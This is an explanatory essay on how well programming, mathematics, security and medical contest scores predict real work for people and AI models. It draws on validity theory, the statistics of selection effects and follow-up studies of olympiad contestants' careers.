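# How well contest performance predicts real-world capability, in people and in AI models

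## What contests measure and what professional work asks for

Programming contests, mathematics olympiads, security competitions and medical licensing exams all have set questions, a time limit and an agreed way of marking the answers. "Contest" here covers all of them, including the exams. Universities, employers and licensing boards use the results to identify able people. AI developers cite them when announcing what a new model can do, and models now win many contests built for humans, or would have placed near the top. Most people who read such an announcement care less about the contest than about whether the model would be good at work in the same field.

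### Four kinds of contest

At the World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), each team of three students from one university shares one computer for five hours and faces ten or more problems. Each problem describes a task in words, and the team writes a program to carry it out. *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (Lin and Cheng, 2025) describes a problem from the 2025 final in which a network of ducts feeds a set of reservoirs. Each duct can be open, shut or partly open, and the program must find the configuration that fills every reservoir soonest. Google's model solved it, but none of the 139 university teams did. The judges accept or reject each program, with a short label such as "wrong answer" or "time-limit exceeded", and give no partial credit. The team that solves the most problems wins.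 Total time breaks ties, and each rejected attempt at a problem that the team later solves adds 20 minutes.

AtCoder, a Japanese contest organiser, runs both algorithm and heuristic contests. The algorithm contests resemble the ICPC. *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* lists five tasks, worth 900 to 2,500 points, with a five-minute penalty for a wrong attempt. *THIRD Programming Contest 2026* (atcoder_official, 2026) describes the aim of the heuristic contests as finding a better solution to a problem whose best solution is hard to find. The final described in *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* was a single problem spread over two days. Contestants could resubmit every five minutes and watch a provisional ranking, but the organisers decided the final ranking on held-back inputs, so a program tuned to the visible cases could fall in the ranking.

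The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a contest for school pupils under 20. Each country sends up to six, and more than 600 take part in all. They get three problems on each of two consecutive days, with four and a half hours a day, and must write out complete proofs. The first problem, from 1959, was to show that the fraction (21n + 4)/(14n + 3) cannot be simplified for any natural number n. Three times the bottom minus twice the top is always 1, so no whole number above 1 divides both. Today's problems are far harder, and in some years nobody solves all six. Under the IMO's *Regulations*, contestants work alone with pens, rulers and compasses. Each proof earns 0 to 7 points, with credit for partial progress, and the team's leaders agree the marks with the host's coordinators.

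In a capture-the-flag contest, or CTF, players break into deliberately vulnerable systems to find a hidden string of text, the flag. *Poster* (Schneider, Neef and Koch, 2026), which looks back on 20 years of running a university team in Berlin, describes two formats. A jeopardy-style event offers a large set of separate puzzles, sorted by category and difficulty, over 24 to 48 hours. *CTF Events* (Janse van Rensburg and Baker, 2021), written for the EU's cybersecurity agency, gives the example of a remote program that crashes and prints the flag when a player sends it too much input. Software checks the flag, so the contest needs no jury. In an attack-defence event, every team gets an identical copy of a machine with around eight flawed services. Each team must repair its own copy without breaking it while using the same flaws to attack the other teams, and the organisers plant fresh flags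 each round for about eight hours. Janse van Rensburg and Baker think the jeopardy format is less realistic, though it is much more common. Other contests are purely defensive. In the Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, as Anthropic describes it, student teams protect a network while the organisers attack it live.

Doctors who want to practise in the United States take the three Steps of the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE). Students at US medical schools typically take Step 1 in their second year and Step 2 in their fourth, according to USMLE's *The Path to Licensure*, and Step 3 in their first year of residency, or hospital training. A typical question describes a patient in a paragraph and lists possible diagnoses or next steps, and the candidate picks one. Step 2 fills a nine-hour session. USMLE's *Step 2 CK* lists sixteen half-hour blocks of up to 20 questions, or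 about 90 seconds per question in a full block. Step 3 takes two days. Besides 412 multiple-choice questions, USMLE's *Step 3 Exam Content* lists 13 or 14 computer simulations, in each of which the candidate manages a case for at most 10 or 20 minutes.

### The working day

Software engineers spend little of their week on the work that programming contests test. In *Time Warp*, Kumar, Goel and colleagues (2025) asked 484 Microsoft developers in mid-2024 how many hours they spent on each of sixteen activities. Meetings and communication took about 12% of the time, coding new features 11%, debugging 9%, designing systems 6% and reviewing other people's code 5%. Only 8% of the developers invited responded, and the survey ran during a company-wide security push, so the exact shares are not very reliable. *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026) puts writing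 code at 29% of the week for a group of 21 developers, with meetings at 17%. The share also depends on what counts as coding. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) cites a survey in which it passes 60% when debugging and refactoring (tidying code without changing what it does) are included.

Software engineers' work has also changed since 2024. *Knowledge Activation* cites a Google Cloud survey of about 5,000 people in which developers spent a median of two hours a day working with AI tools. Engineers now spend more of their effort deciding whether code from AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, is fit to use. Of about 200 developers surveyed for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with what the agents produce. ICPC contestants don't have to review a stranger's program or maintain it for five years.

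A research mathematician has a looser schedule and has to find their own problems. Much of the skill lies in choosing a question that is both worth answering and within reach. The choice can be wrong, because the conjecture may be false or someone may have already settled it under another name. Work on one question can last for months or years, interrupted by teaching, reading and conversations with colleagues. The mathematician then writes up the result, and referees may take months more to decide whether the proof holds and whether the result matters.

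A professional security tester works on a client's whole network. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) divides this work into phases. The tester gathers information about the target, identifies its services and possible ways in, breaks in through one of them, and then tries to gain higher privileges and reach other machines. A CTF puzzle starts the player somewhere in the middle of that sequence. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) describes a similar limitation in CTF-based tests of AI models, which typically supply one preselected target with no active defences and so may overstate performance in real engagements. Professional defenders, meanwhile, find that most of the alarms they investigate are harmless, and they cannot simply switch off a vulnerable service that the business needs.

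Hospital doctors spend much of their working time away from patients. For *Quantifying and Visualizing Emergency Physician Workflow* (Henreid, Ioannides and colleagues, 2026), an observer followed 20 emergency doctors through one shift each in 2019. The median doctor spent 34% of the shift at a computer, 27% with patients and 16% talking with staff, then worked at the computer for over an hour after the shift ended. No doctor stayed at one bedside for longer than 22 minutes. *Use of a Real-Time Locating System to Assess Internal Medicine Resident Location* (Rosen, Bertram and colleagues, 2022) tracked 43 first-year doctors at a Baltimore hospital by electronic badge and found that they spent 13% of their time in patients' rooms and 33% in workrooms. The badges recorded only location, and doctors do plenty of medical thinking in workrooms. Still, an exam question gives the relevant facts in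 one paragraph, while a doctor on a ward has to collect them from a patient who may be confused, a nurse, old records and a colleague on the phone.

### Contest and job compared

| | In the contest | In the job |
|---|---|---|
| Who finds the problem? | The organisers, who state it in full | The engineer, from a vague request; the mathematician, by choice; the tester, by searching; the doctor, by questioning and examining |
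| Does anyone know that an answer exists? | Nearly always: somebody has solved the problem or planted the flaw. In heuristic contests nobody knows the best possible score | Often not: the conjecture may be false, the system may have no usable flaw, the symptoms may never get a name |
| Length | From 90 seconds for an exam question to two days for a contest | From minutes for an urgent treatment to years for a theorem |
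| Feedback | Almost at once in programming and security; after the event in olympiads and exams | Slow and patchy: a bug may surface months later, and a discharged patient may never come back |
| Other people | None, or a small team; live opponents in attack-defence events | Colleagues, clients, patients and, in security, real adversaries |
| Cost of error | Lost points or penalty minutes | An outage, a break-in, a false result that others build on, a patient's death |
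| Who judges? | Software, an answer key, or markers with a scheme | Users, reviewers, referees, clients and patients, who may disagree |

The second row matters more than it may seem to. ICPC judges solve every problem before the final, and countries that propose olympiad problems send in solutions with them. A contestant who is stuck therefore knows that a solution exists, that it can be worked out in a few hours and that it probably needs no specialist theory, which helps in deciding whether to go on. The tester who has found nothing by Thursday can't tell whether the system is sound or they have missed something, although the client wants an answer.

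Contests are also harder than the job in some ways. An ICPC final contains harder algorithms than most engineers meet in a year, under a time limit that few employers would set, and olympiad contestants may not consult books. Someone can do badly at either and still be excellent at the work. Some formats are also much closer to practice than others. An attack-defence team has to keep its services running while under attack, as a real defender does, and a heuristic contest rewards gradual improvement of a kind that engineers would recognise.

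### The language of measurement

Researchers who study tests call the contest score a *predictor*, and they call the real-world outcome it should forecast a *criterion*. The criterion might be how many of a doctor's patients die, or how much of an engineer's code a project accepts. *Predictive validity* is the strength of the link between a score and a criterion measured later.

The usual measure of that strength is a *correlation*, a number from −1 to 1, written r. It is calculated by restating each score as a distance from the average, in units of the typical spread (standard deviations), then multiplying each person's two distances together and averaging the products. Zero means that the two measures have no straight-line relationship, and 1 means that they rise in perfect step. If you pick two people at random and bet that the one with the higher contest score is also better at the job,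 you will win about 50 times in 100 at a correlation of 0, 53 times at 0.1, 60 times at 0.3 and 67 times at 0.5. (These figures assume that both measures follow a bell curve, which makes the chance of winning ½ + arcsin(r)/π.) Most people who design selection tests would be pleased with a correlation of 0.5, but you would still lose the bet one time in three. A correlation of 0.3 is little help in judging any one candidate, but it makes a noticeable difference to an employer who hires hundreds of people.

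*Construct validity* is the separate question of whether a test measures the ability it is named for. If candidates run out of time on a medical exam because they read slowly, the score partly measures reading speed. The exam might still predict something useful about doctors, for reasons that have little to do with medicine.

Three more terms come up mainly with AI models. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that developers use to compare models. *Saturation* occurs when the leading models all score so close to the maximum that the benchmark no longer separates them. If five models score between 96 and 98 out of 100, a couple of badly worded questions can decide the order. *Contamination* means that the model's training text included the questions or answers, so a high score may reflect memory. Old contest problems are especially exposed because contestants and organisers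 publish solutions. Anthropic said it entered its model Claude in live security contests during 2025 partly because the challenges were new, so the model could not have trained on the answers.

### Ranking and sufficiency

People use contest results to answer two different questions, often without distinguishing them. The first is whether people or models that score higher are also better at the job. The second is whether a given score means that a person or model can do the job at all.

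The olympiad ranks contestants against each other. About half get medals, in a ratio of roughly one gold to two silvers and three bronzes, however strong the contestants are that year. The medical exam, the USMLE, tests whether candidates meet a set standard. Officially, those who pass each Step have shown that they "understand and can apply medical knowledge", along with clinical concepts and basic patient skills, to the level that a licence requires. But people also use the exam to rank candidates. Step 1 now reports only pass or fail, and Blueprint Prep's *Everything You Need To Know About the Structure of USMLE Step 2* tells students that the Step 2 score therefore counts for more when they apply for hospital posts. The company sells exam preparation, so it has a reason to stress the point.

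Whether a score predicts who will do better and whether it shows that someone can do the job are separate questions, and good evidence on one can be worthless on the other. Suppose that three models score 60, 75 and 90 on a benchmark and then complete 2%, 4% and 6% of the real tasks at some firm. The correlation is a perfect 1, but the best model still fails 94% of the tasks. Conversely, every doctor above a pass mark might practise safely, while those who passed by forty points do no better than those who passed by one. Even a high correlation is evidence only about how people or models rank against each other. To learn whether a score is high enough, somebody has to set a standard for the job and check how often people or models with that score meet it.

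Whether a correct ranking of models is enough depends on the decision. It is largely enough for a company choosing between two coding assistants. But a developer who must decide whether a model could carry out a serious cyberattack needs to know what the model can do, which can't be determined from its rank alone.

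## What measurement theory says should carry over, and what should not

In the early 1950s, a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to settle what a publisher should have to check before selling a psychological test. Two of its members, Cronbach and Meehl, wrote up the hardest part of the problem in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), which also describes easier cases. An employer may ask applicants to manipulate blocks without being interested in that skill itself. If the scores predict job performance, the test has predictive validity, and the employer need not know why. If the test is instead a sample of the work itself, the tester has to show that the sample covers the work properly, which Cronbach and Meehl call content validity.

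Construct validity matters when someone interprets a test score as a measure of a *construct*, an attribute such as anxiety or mathematical ability that nobody can observe directly but that should show in how people perform. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test whose scores correlate at 0.5 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough to justify using the test to predict sweating, but using it to measure proneness to anxiety requires much more evidence, because the test might actually measure academic ambition. It would help to know that patients with anxiety score higher than other people and that friends rate high scorers as tense. If the scores were also unrelated to career aims, ambition would be a less likely explanation. Cronbach and Meehl call the whole web of expected relationships a *nomological network*. When a prediction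 from the network fails, the test, the theory or the experiment may be at fault, and you can't tell which from the failure alone.

In "Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" (1955), Cronbach and Meehl wrote, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." An olympiad score can be good evidence for one conclusion and poor evidence for another, so it makes little sense to call the olympiad valid or invalid without stating the conclusion.

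Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, describes two ways a score can mislead, and thinks every test suffers from both. The test may leave out important parts of the ability (*construct underrepresentation*), as a contest does if contestants never have to find the problem themselves. It may also measure things unrelated to the ability (*construct-irrelevant variance*), which can make the test too hard, as difficult English does in a chemistry exam, or too easy, as a reading passage does for candidates who already know it well. If a test is meant only to predict job performance, measuring an extra skill does no harm when the job needs that skill too.

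Messick also treated the social consequences of using a test as part of its validity. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objects that this mixes two incompatible concerns: what a score means, and whether a particular use of it is justified. The distinction is useful for AI models because evidence that a benchmark measures hacking skill does not establish at what score a developer should have to add safeguards.

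### AI benchmarks by the same standard

In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) applied these ideas to benchmarks that researchers treated as measures of general ability. They compared these benchmarks to a museum in a Sesame Street book that claims to hold everything in the world, with a Carrot Room and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside. One example is GLUE, a set of eight or nine language tasks that its makers presented as a test of general language understanding. The makers collected 30 proposals in an informal survey of colleagues and filtered them largely on practical grounds, such as licensing and awkward formats. They did not derive the tasks from a theory of what understanding a language involves. Microsoft nonetheless described beating the human score on GLUE's successor in 2021 as a milestone towards general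 AI.

Part of this criticism doesn't apply to contests. A programming final is a well-defined task, and its organisers don't present it as a measure of general intelligence. Any claims that go too far come from people who quote the result.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers on language-model benchmarks, selected from 46,114 papers published at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Twenty-nine experts coded each benchmark's definitions, tasks, scoring and claims. Definitions appeared in 78% of the papers, but nearly half of them were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, while 38% drew on human exams and other existing sources. Only 53% of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, 31% compared it with a more realistic setting, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical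 tests to compare models. The coding was fairly noisy, with agreement beyond chance averaging 0.52 (1 is perfect) on the 46 papers that the team reviewed twice. A few percentage points either way mean little, but the shortage of real-world tasks is too large to be a coding error. The sample also omits benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

Bean and colleagues' review recorded only what papers reported. A benchmark that nobody has validated may still predict real work quite well, though there is no reason to assume that it does. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) therefore goes too far in concluding from the review that many benchmarks are "largely useless".

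*Measurement to Meaning* (2025) suggests that imperfect tests can still be useful if claims are fitted to the evidence. If a system solves olympiad problems accurately, someone might claim that it can also answer questions from a linear algebra textbook, or that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert. The textbook claim concerns a criterion, which anyone can check by giving the system the textbook questions. If olympiad scores predict textbook scores, they are valid for that purpose even if nobody can define "mathematical reasoning". The claim about expert reasoning concerns a construct, so it needs a nomological network, which researchers have not yet worked out for AI. The paper considers the textbook claim reasonable because olympiad problems often involve undergraduate techniques. That reason is doubtful because the olympiad's setters aim for problems that can be solved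 with school mathematics, so even the textbook claim needs checking. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a policy brief based on the paper, describes leaps like the one from olympiad accuracy to expert reasoning as common.

### From solved problems to a job done

The measurement specialist Michael Kane divided the argument from a test to a decision into four inferences. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a guide to his framework, lists them as scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and implications. For example, a manager might conclude that a model can replace an engineer because ten of its twelve programs were accepted in a programming final.

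A manager who uses a score to predict ability first has to trust the marking. In a programming contest this is fairly safe, because software runs each program on hidden test cases, although a faulty program can pass if the cases miss the fault. AI benchmarks may also mark a right answer wrong because of its format. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and set four of the benchmarks aside because of this problem. Those four ranked the models quite differently from an older dataset, probably because the prompts had handled the answer format differently.

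The next step is generalisation, from these twelve problems to others of the same kind. Twelve is a small sample, and a model that solves 70% of such problems in the long run has about a one-in-four chance of solving at least ten of them. Luck matters less with more problems. *Benchmarks as Microscopes* (2024) notes that scores on one test set often predict scores on similar sets, reliably enough that a failure to do so can be evidence of contamination.

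The argument is usually weakest at extrapolation, the step from contest problems to the engineer's actual work. Everything in the job that the contest leaves out matters at this step. *Validation of educational assessments* lists the authenticity of the test's setting among the evidence for extrapolation, and that authenticity is low for most contests. *Benchmarks as Microscopes* finds that claims about models' real-world reliability are often unsupported.

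Even if the model does most of the work well, the manager still has to decide whether "most" is enough, which depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Raji and colleagues quote the machine-learning researcher Kiri Wagstaff, who observed that 80% accuracy might be good enough for classifying irises, but anyone about to eat a wild mushroom would want 99% or more.

The correlation between a contest score and job performance can be modest even when each link between them looks strong on its own. Suppose the score correlates at 0.9 with skill at contest problems in general, this skill at 0.8 with broader engineering ability, and that ability at 0.6 with job performance. If the score has no other connection with the job, the correlations multiply, and the score correlates with job performance at only 0.43.

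### What selection does to a correlation

Comparing contest scores with performance at work is the obvious way to check extrapolation, but a firm can only observe how the people it hired perform, and a comparison of leading models covers only those that score well. Messick lists "highly restricted score ranges" among the reasons researchers sometimes have to do without this kind of evidence.

The effect on the correlation is easy to work out. Measure contest score and job performance in standard deviations, and let them correlate at r in the whole population. A person's expected performance is then r times their contest score. The contest score accounts for r² of the variance in performance, and everything else accounts for the remaining 1 − r². Now keep only people with high contest scores, and let u be the spread of their scores as a fraction of the population's. The contest score now contributes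 only r²u², while the contribution of everything else is unchanged. The new correlation is the square root of the contest score's share of the total:

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

With r = 0.5 and u = 0.4, this gives 0.2/√0.79, or about 0.22. Keeping the top tenth of a bell-shaped distribution gives a u of roughly 0.4. Within that group, the person with the higher contest score is the better performer in about 57 of 100 pairs, compared with 67 in the whole population. If the firm keeps only the top hundredth, the correlation drops to about 0.18. A correlation that is useful among applicants can therefore be weak among elite employees. Researchers can use the formula in reverse to estimate the original correlation, provided that selection was on contest score alone and the relationship is a straight line with the same scatter throughout.

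Conversely, a wider spread among the models raises the correlation. If a study mixes very small models with very large ones, so that the spread is twice that of the models a buyer would consider, a correlation of 0.5 becomes 0.76. A strong reported correlation between a benchmark and real work is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how different the models were.

Selecting on both traits at once can create a negative correlation between them. Suppose a firm hires the top tenth of applicants based on the sum of contest score and job skill, both normally distributed with the same spread. An applicant with a mediocre contest score gets in only with very high job skill, and vice versa. Among the people hired, higher contest scores therefore tend to go with lower job skill, even if the two were unrelated among applicants.

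To find the size of the effect, let S be the sum of the two traits and D the difference. S has a variance of 2(1 + r) and D a variance of 2(1 − r), and the two are independent, so selecting on S does nothing to D. Taking the top tenth reduces the variance of S to about 0.169 of what it was; call this fraction k. The contest score is half of S + D and job skill is half of S − D, so among those hired they correlate at:

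[k(1 + r) − (1 − r)] / [k(1 + r) + (1 − r)]

If the traits are unrelated among applicants, their correlation among employees is about −0.71. If they correlate at 0.5 among applicants, the correlation among employees is still about −0.33, and it turns positive only when the correlation among applicants exceeds 0.71. So the way Google hired could explain its finding that contest winners tended to do worse in the job. A comparison of AI models can be distorted in the same way if models are included either for scoring well on benchmarks or for having a good reputation among users.

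### Why a model's score may mean less than a person's

Messick writes that a score depends on who is taking the test as well as on the questions, and that it always takes evidence to show whether a score means the same thing for another group. Nearly everything known about what exam and contest results predict comes from people, and there are several reasons to think those findings might not hold for models.

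One is that the people who write exams leave out abilities they can take for granted. Someone who wins an olympiad medal can also follow a conversation, remember what happened a few days ago and notice when a question makes no sense, so nobody tests for these abilities. Raji and colleagues similarly point out that a human who knows a language can use it in any task that involves that language. Models may have some of these abilities without the others. Bean and colleagues give an example from the AIME, an American mathematics exam that bans calculators and uses numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy. A strong human candidate could cope with longer numbers given time, but the language models that Bean and colleagues had in mind struggled with them, and their exam scores did not reflect this.

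Training can widen the gap. Developers train models on large numbers of problems whose answers a program can check, because the results determine which attempts to reinforce. Contest problems suit this well, whereas no program can check whether a client got what they needed from a vague request. The human equivalent is coaching. Cronbach and Meehl, drawing on the psychologist Harold Gulliksen, argue that a test is still a valid measure of intellectual functioning if coaching improves a pupil's schoolwork as well as the score, but a poor one if coaching improves only the score. Bean and colleagues add that this can happen without anybody intending it. Researchers keep the methods that raise scores on a popular benchmark, and over the years their methods come to fit it.

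Contamination can also inflate scores. Bean and colleagues report that models do significantly worse on newly written questions like those in GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, probably because the original questions were in the training data. This is the same problem, on a much larger scale, as Messick's example of a reading test whose passage is already familiar to some test-takers.

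Models can also make far more attempts than a person. Suppose a model solves a problem on one try in twenty. If it makes 100 independent attempts and there is a way to recognise a right answer, it will succeed 99.4% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). Without a way to recognise one, it has to pick one of its answers, and its chance is still 5% unless the right answers stand out. Real attempts tend to repeat the same mistakes, so the gain is smaller in practice. But Bean and colleagues cite a case where a model's best scores came from answers it rarely produced, so it could do the tasks but was unlikely to on any one try. A lot of professional work has no answer key, and the 5% figure is the relevant one for that work.

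### The reply

A model cannot remember the solution to a problem that nobody had published when its training ended. The 2025 ICPC problem that Google's model solved and no university team did was new to everyone in the contest. Familiarity with similar problems may still have helped the model, but human contestants also spend years practicing on old problems, and people do not usually discount their results for it.

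Training on contest problems doesn't have to be narrow, either. It may teach a model to keep track of a long argument, check its work and drop an approach that isn't working, all of which are useful elsewhere. Under Gulliksen's distinction, the coaching counts against the contest only if it raises the score without improving other work. A firm that can afford the same system and computing power can also make many attempts, and so gets the same ability. The objection to many attempts has less force in software engineering than in, say, medicine, because software engineers often have automated tests that can pick out a good attempt.

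Models tend to improve at many things together. *Measurement to Meaning* criticizes loose claims but accepts that better training methods that raise scores on several benchmarks also tend to help on new, real-world tasks. A single common factor accounts for much of the variation in scores between models. Desai and colleagues found that reasoning and knowledge benchmarks rank models in much the same order, often agreeing as closely as two benchmarks of the same kind.

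They also predicted which individual questions a model would get right. For each pair of benchmarks, they first gave the model a single ability level for both, then a separate level for each. If the benchmarks measured different skills, the separate levels should predict much better. They scored the predictions by the probability of ranking a correct answer above an incorrect one. For pairs of one reasoning and one knowledge benchmark, separate levels raised this probability by only 0.011. The method can detect a difference where there is one, since the gain was 0.062 when one benchmark tested whether models refuse harmful requests and the other tested whether they refuse too much.

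This is good evidence that models with one exam-like skill tend to have others, but weaker evidence about work. All of the benchmarks were single exchanges, with no task that took days. The open models ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and such a wide range raises correlations. When Desai and colleagues predicted how strongly two benchmarks would correlate, a shared scoring format had about twice the weight of a shared concept. An olympiad problem and a year of research have very different formats.

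Even if contest skill and job skill rise together in models, a given contest score may not imply the same job performance in a model as in a person. Suppose that human engineers who score 80 in a contest complete 70% of their assigned jobs, that models scoring 80 complete 20%, and that ten more points add ten percentage points in both groups. The correlation between score and completion rate could be equally high in both groups, but someone who used the human data to predict a model's completion rate would overestimate it by 50 percentage points. Employers have had decades to learn how people's scores relate to their work, whereas researchers have to measure this relationship afresh for models, and perhaps again for each new generation. Unlike employers, though, researchers can run the same model on the contest and on samples of the work as often as they like before anyone relies on it.

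## Following contestants into their careers

Careers take decades, so studying how well contest results predict them means tracing people who competed years ago. The mathematics olympiad suits this well because its organisers publish every contestant's score, and public databases cover nearly everyone who goes on to do mathematical research.

### Olympiad scores and careers in mathematics

In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) traced all 4,710 people who took part in the IMO between 1981 and 2000. For anyone who competed more than once, they used the last result. They looked up doctorates in the Mathematics Genealogy Project, a volunteer-run list of more than 200,000 mathematicians, and counted papers and citations up to 2015 in the American Mathematical Society's database. They also recorded who had spoken at the International Congress of Mathematicians, an honour in the field,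 and who had won a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics.

Higher scorers did better on every measure. After allowing for country and year, each extra point out of 42 went with a 1 percentage point higher chance of earning a doctorate in mathematics, 2.6% more papers and 4.3% more citations. The average contestant scored 16, and 22% of contestants earned a doctorate, so someone with 26 points had a chance of about 32%. The correlation between score and earning a doctorate is roughly 0.28. (A score one standard deviation higher, or 11.3 points, goes with a chance about 11 percentage points higher, which is 0.28 of the standard deviation for earning a doctorate.) Everyone in the sample had already won a place on a national team, and this range restriction probably makes the correlation weaker than it would be among all pupils.

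The pattern also holds among people who all earned doctorates. Comparing them helps because high scorers may be more likely to pursue a doctorate simply because they like mathematics more. Agarwal and Gaule compared 145 gold medallists and 520 silver and bronze medallists, all of whom had mathematics doctorates, to about 9,000 other people who had earned theirs at ten top-ranked universities. The medallists published more papers and received more citations than the other graduates, and the gold medallists did best.

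Points on the hardest problems predicted contestants' later careers best. The third problem on each day is usually the most difficult, and Agarwal and Gaule's *Online Appendix* (2020) separates points on those two problems from points on the other four. Each point on a hard problem was associated with a 1.3 percentage point higher chance of earning a doctorate, compared with 0.9 for each point on an easier one. That difference could be due to chance, but points on the hard problems had the stronger association with all six outcomes, including winning a Fields Medal.

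A high score might also help a career directly, by impressing universities or giving a teenager confidence. Agarwal and Gaule tested this by comparing contestants just above and just below the medal cut-offs. In 2000, for example, 30 points earned a gold medal and 29 earned a silver. Contestants with those two scores are almost equally good, but one has a much better medal on their CV. The cut-offs change every year and contestants don't know them in advance, so nobody can aim to land just above one. If the medal itself helped careers, the share of contestants with doctorates should jump at the cut-off.

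Across the gold, silver and bronze cut-offs combined, contestants who just earned the better medal were 1.4 percentage points more likely to get a doctorate than those who just missed it, with a margin of error of about 5 points either way. Their papers and citations also differed little. The doctorate result rules out a large effect of the medal but not a modest one, and Agarwal and Gaule describe their estimates as very imprecise. At the bronze cut-off alone, those who just earned a medal were 11 points less likely to get a doctorate, which probably reflects chance. The method also cannot detect benefits that everyone near a cut-off shares, such as years of training or a place on the team.

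In *A few shockingly linear graphs*, the olympiad coach Evan Chen (2018) was surprised by the medal result because "gold" sounds so much better than "silver". Chen also noted that these contestants trained before online courses and forums became common. Graphs for later contestants might look different, though Chen could not say in which direction.

### The same score in different countries

Contestants from poorer countries produced less mathematics than contestants from richer ones with the same score. Agarwal and Gaule report that those from low-income countries published 34% fewer papers and received 56% fewer citations than those from high-income countries. These figures are coefficients from a regression on logarithms, read directly as percentages. Converted properly, the gaps are about 29% and 43%, which is still large. Contestants from low-income countries were also 15 percentage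 points less likely to earn a doctorate, while an average of 26% of those from high-income countries earned one.

Dividing the deficit by the gain from each extra point converts it into olympiad points. A contestant from a low-income country needed 12 to 14 more points (more than a standard deviation of the scores) to have the same expected record as one from a high-income country.

The data show only that the two groups had equal scores, though Agarwal and Gaule call them equally talented. Contestants from poorer countries may have trained harder for the olympiad, in which case the same score would reflect less underlying ability. Or they may have seen the olympiad mainly as a way into a good university. Agarwal and Gaule think it more likely that richer countries have the better training. To explain why fewer contestants from poorer countries became mathematicians, they point to weaker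 universities and the pull of better-paid work. They found no sign that the missing mathematicians had moved into other academic fields, and no clear sign of a move into visible jobs in industry.

Money seems to be part of the explanation. A research brief from the Cato Institute (2021), based on related work by Agarwal, Gaule and two colleagues, projects that easing the financial barriers to studying in the United States could raise the scientific output of future cohorts of top talent by 42%, though nobody has tested this.

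Whatever the cause, the olympiad is a human example of a problem the previous section raised about AI models. Within each group of countries, contestants with higher scores are more likely to earn a doctorate, so the contest ranks people usefully. But a prediction based on figures from rich countries would have greatly overestimated how many doctorates Vietnamese or Indian medallists would earn.

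### Medallists and science prizes

*Finding Young Einsteins* (Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang, 2025) extended the follow-up from mathematics to the international science olympiads. About 1,000 students a year win medals in these contests. Medallists go on to win 10% of the most prestigious science prizes, at 20 times the rate of graduates of top universities. Three in every 100 gold medallists at the mathematical olympiad win a major prize, 60 times the rate among MIT alumni.

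The 2024 draft by Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang had lower figures throughout: 5% of prizes, 10 times the rate of top graduates, one gold medallist in 56, and 40 times the MIT rate. The abstract of the 2025 version does not explain the increase. The draft covered 126 awards, chosen by views of their Wikipedia pages. Using a shorter list of more prestigious awards could raise the figures if medallists' advantage is greatest at the very top. Both versions find a large advantage, but its exact size is uncertain because the estimated ratio doubled in a year.

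The ratio also depends on the comparison group. The draft compares about 21,000 medallists with about 813,000 people who studied at ten leading universities, a group about 38 times as large. If Harvard or Cambridge selected the best one in every 38 of its students, that group would also win prizes at a much higher rate than the rest. The ratio therefore shows that an olympiad medal is a more selective signal than a place at a top university, which is useful to know about a 17-year-old. It doesn't show that olympiads find talent better than an equally selective use of university grades would.

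The mathematical olympiad accounts for most of the effect. According to the draft, its contestants won 82% of the prizes that went to olympiad contestants, including 11 outside mathematics. Contestants from the informatics (programming) olympiad won 10 prizes, those from physics won 9, those from chemistry won one, and those from biology won none.

Mathematics contestants may have done better because laboratory science depends more on equipment and luck, but that would not easily explain the prizes they won in other subjects. Agarwal and colleagues also suggest that mathematics contests need only pen and paper, so they reach more pupils and find stronger ones. The biology olympiad began only in 1990, and prizes often come late in a career, so its lack of prizewinners is weak evidence that the contest predicts nothing.

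Prizes and doctorates are also an odd way to judge programmers. Agarwal and colleagues followed the top 100 scorers in each of the five olympiads held in 2000. Of the mathematicians, 65% earned a doctorate in some subject, compared with 46% of the programmers and about 1% of the general US population. The draft mentions that three members of OpenAI's founding team, Greg Brockman, Wojciech Zaremba and John Schulman, took part in olympiads. A study like this one, which counts doctorates and science prizes, would miss successes such as founding a company.

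### How rare the top outcomes are

Agarwal and Gaule found that, among people with doctorates in mathematics, International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallists were 50 times as likely to win a Fields Medal as graduates of the ten top-ranked universities. *The Talent Equation* (IMF, 2025) reports that half of all Fields medallists had competed in the olympiad. Two of the four 2026 medallists, Yu Deng and Jacob Tsimerman, had won olympiad gold, according to *Former IMO Contestants Among the 2026 Fields Medalists* (International Mathematical Olympiad, 2026).

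Half of Fields medallists were olympiad contestants, but only about 0.2% of the contestants in Agarwal and Gaule's sample, or roughly nine people, became Fields medallists. The ratio of 50 is based on fewer than ten gold medallists, so two or three more or fewer would change it substantially. The Fields Medal also goes only to mathematicians under 40, which favours people who start early, as olympiad contestants do.

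The same relationship looks much weaker when expressed as a correlation. Each extra olympiad point raises the chance of a Fields Medal by 0.03 percentage points, which works out at a correlation of about 0.08. A correlation with an outcome this rare can never be high. If scores followed a bell curve and the Fields Medals went to exactly the top 0.2% of scorers, the correlation would still be only about 0.14. For rare achievements, it is more informative to ask how often they happen among people with a given score. Even on the higher 2025 figures, 97 of every 100 mathematics gold medallists never win a major science prize.

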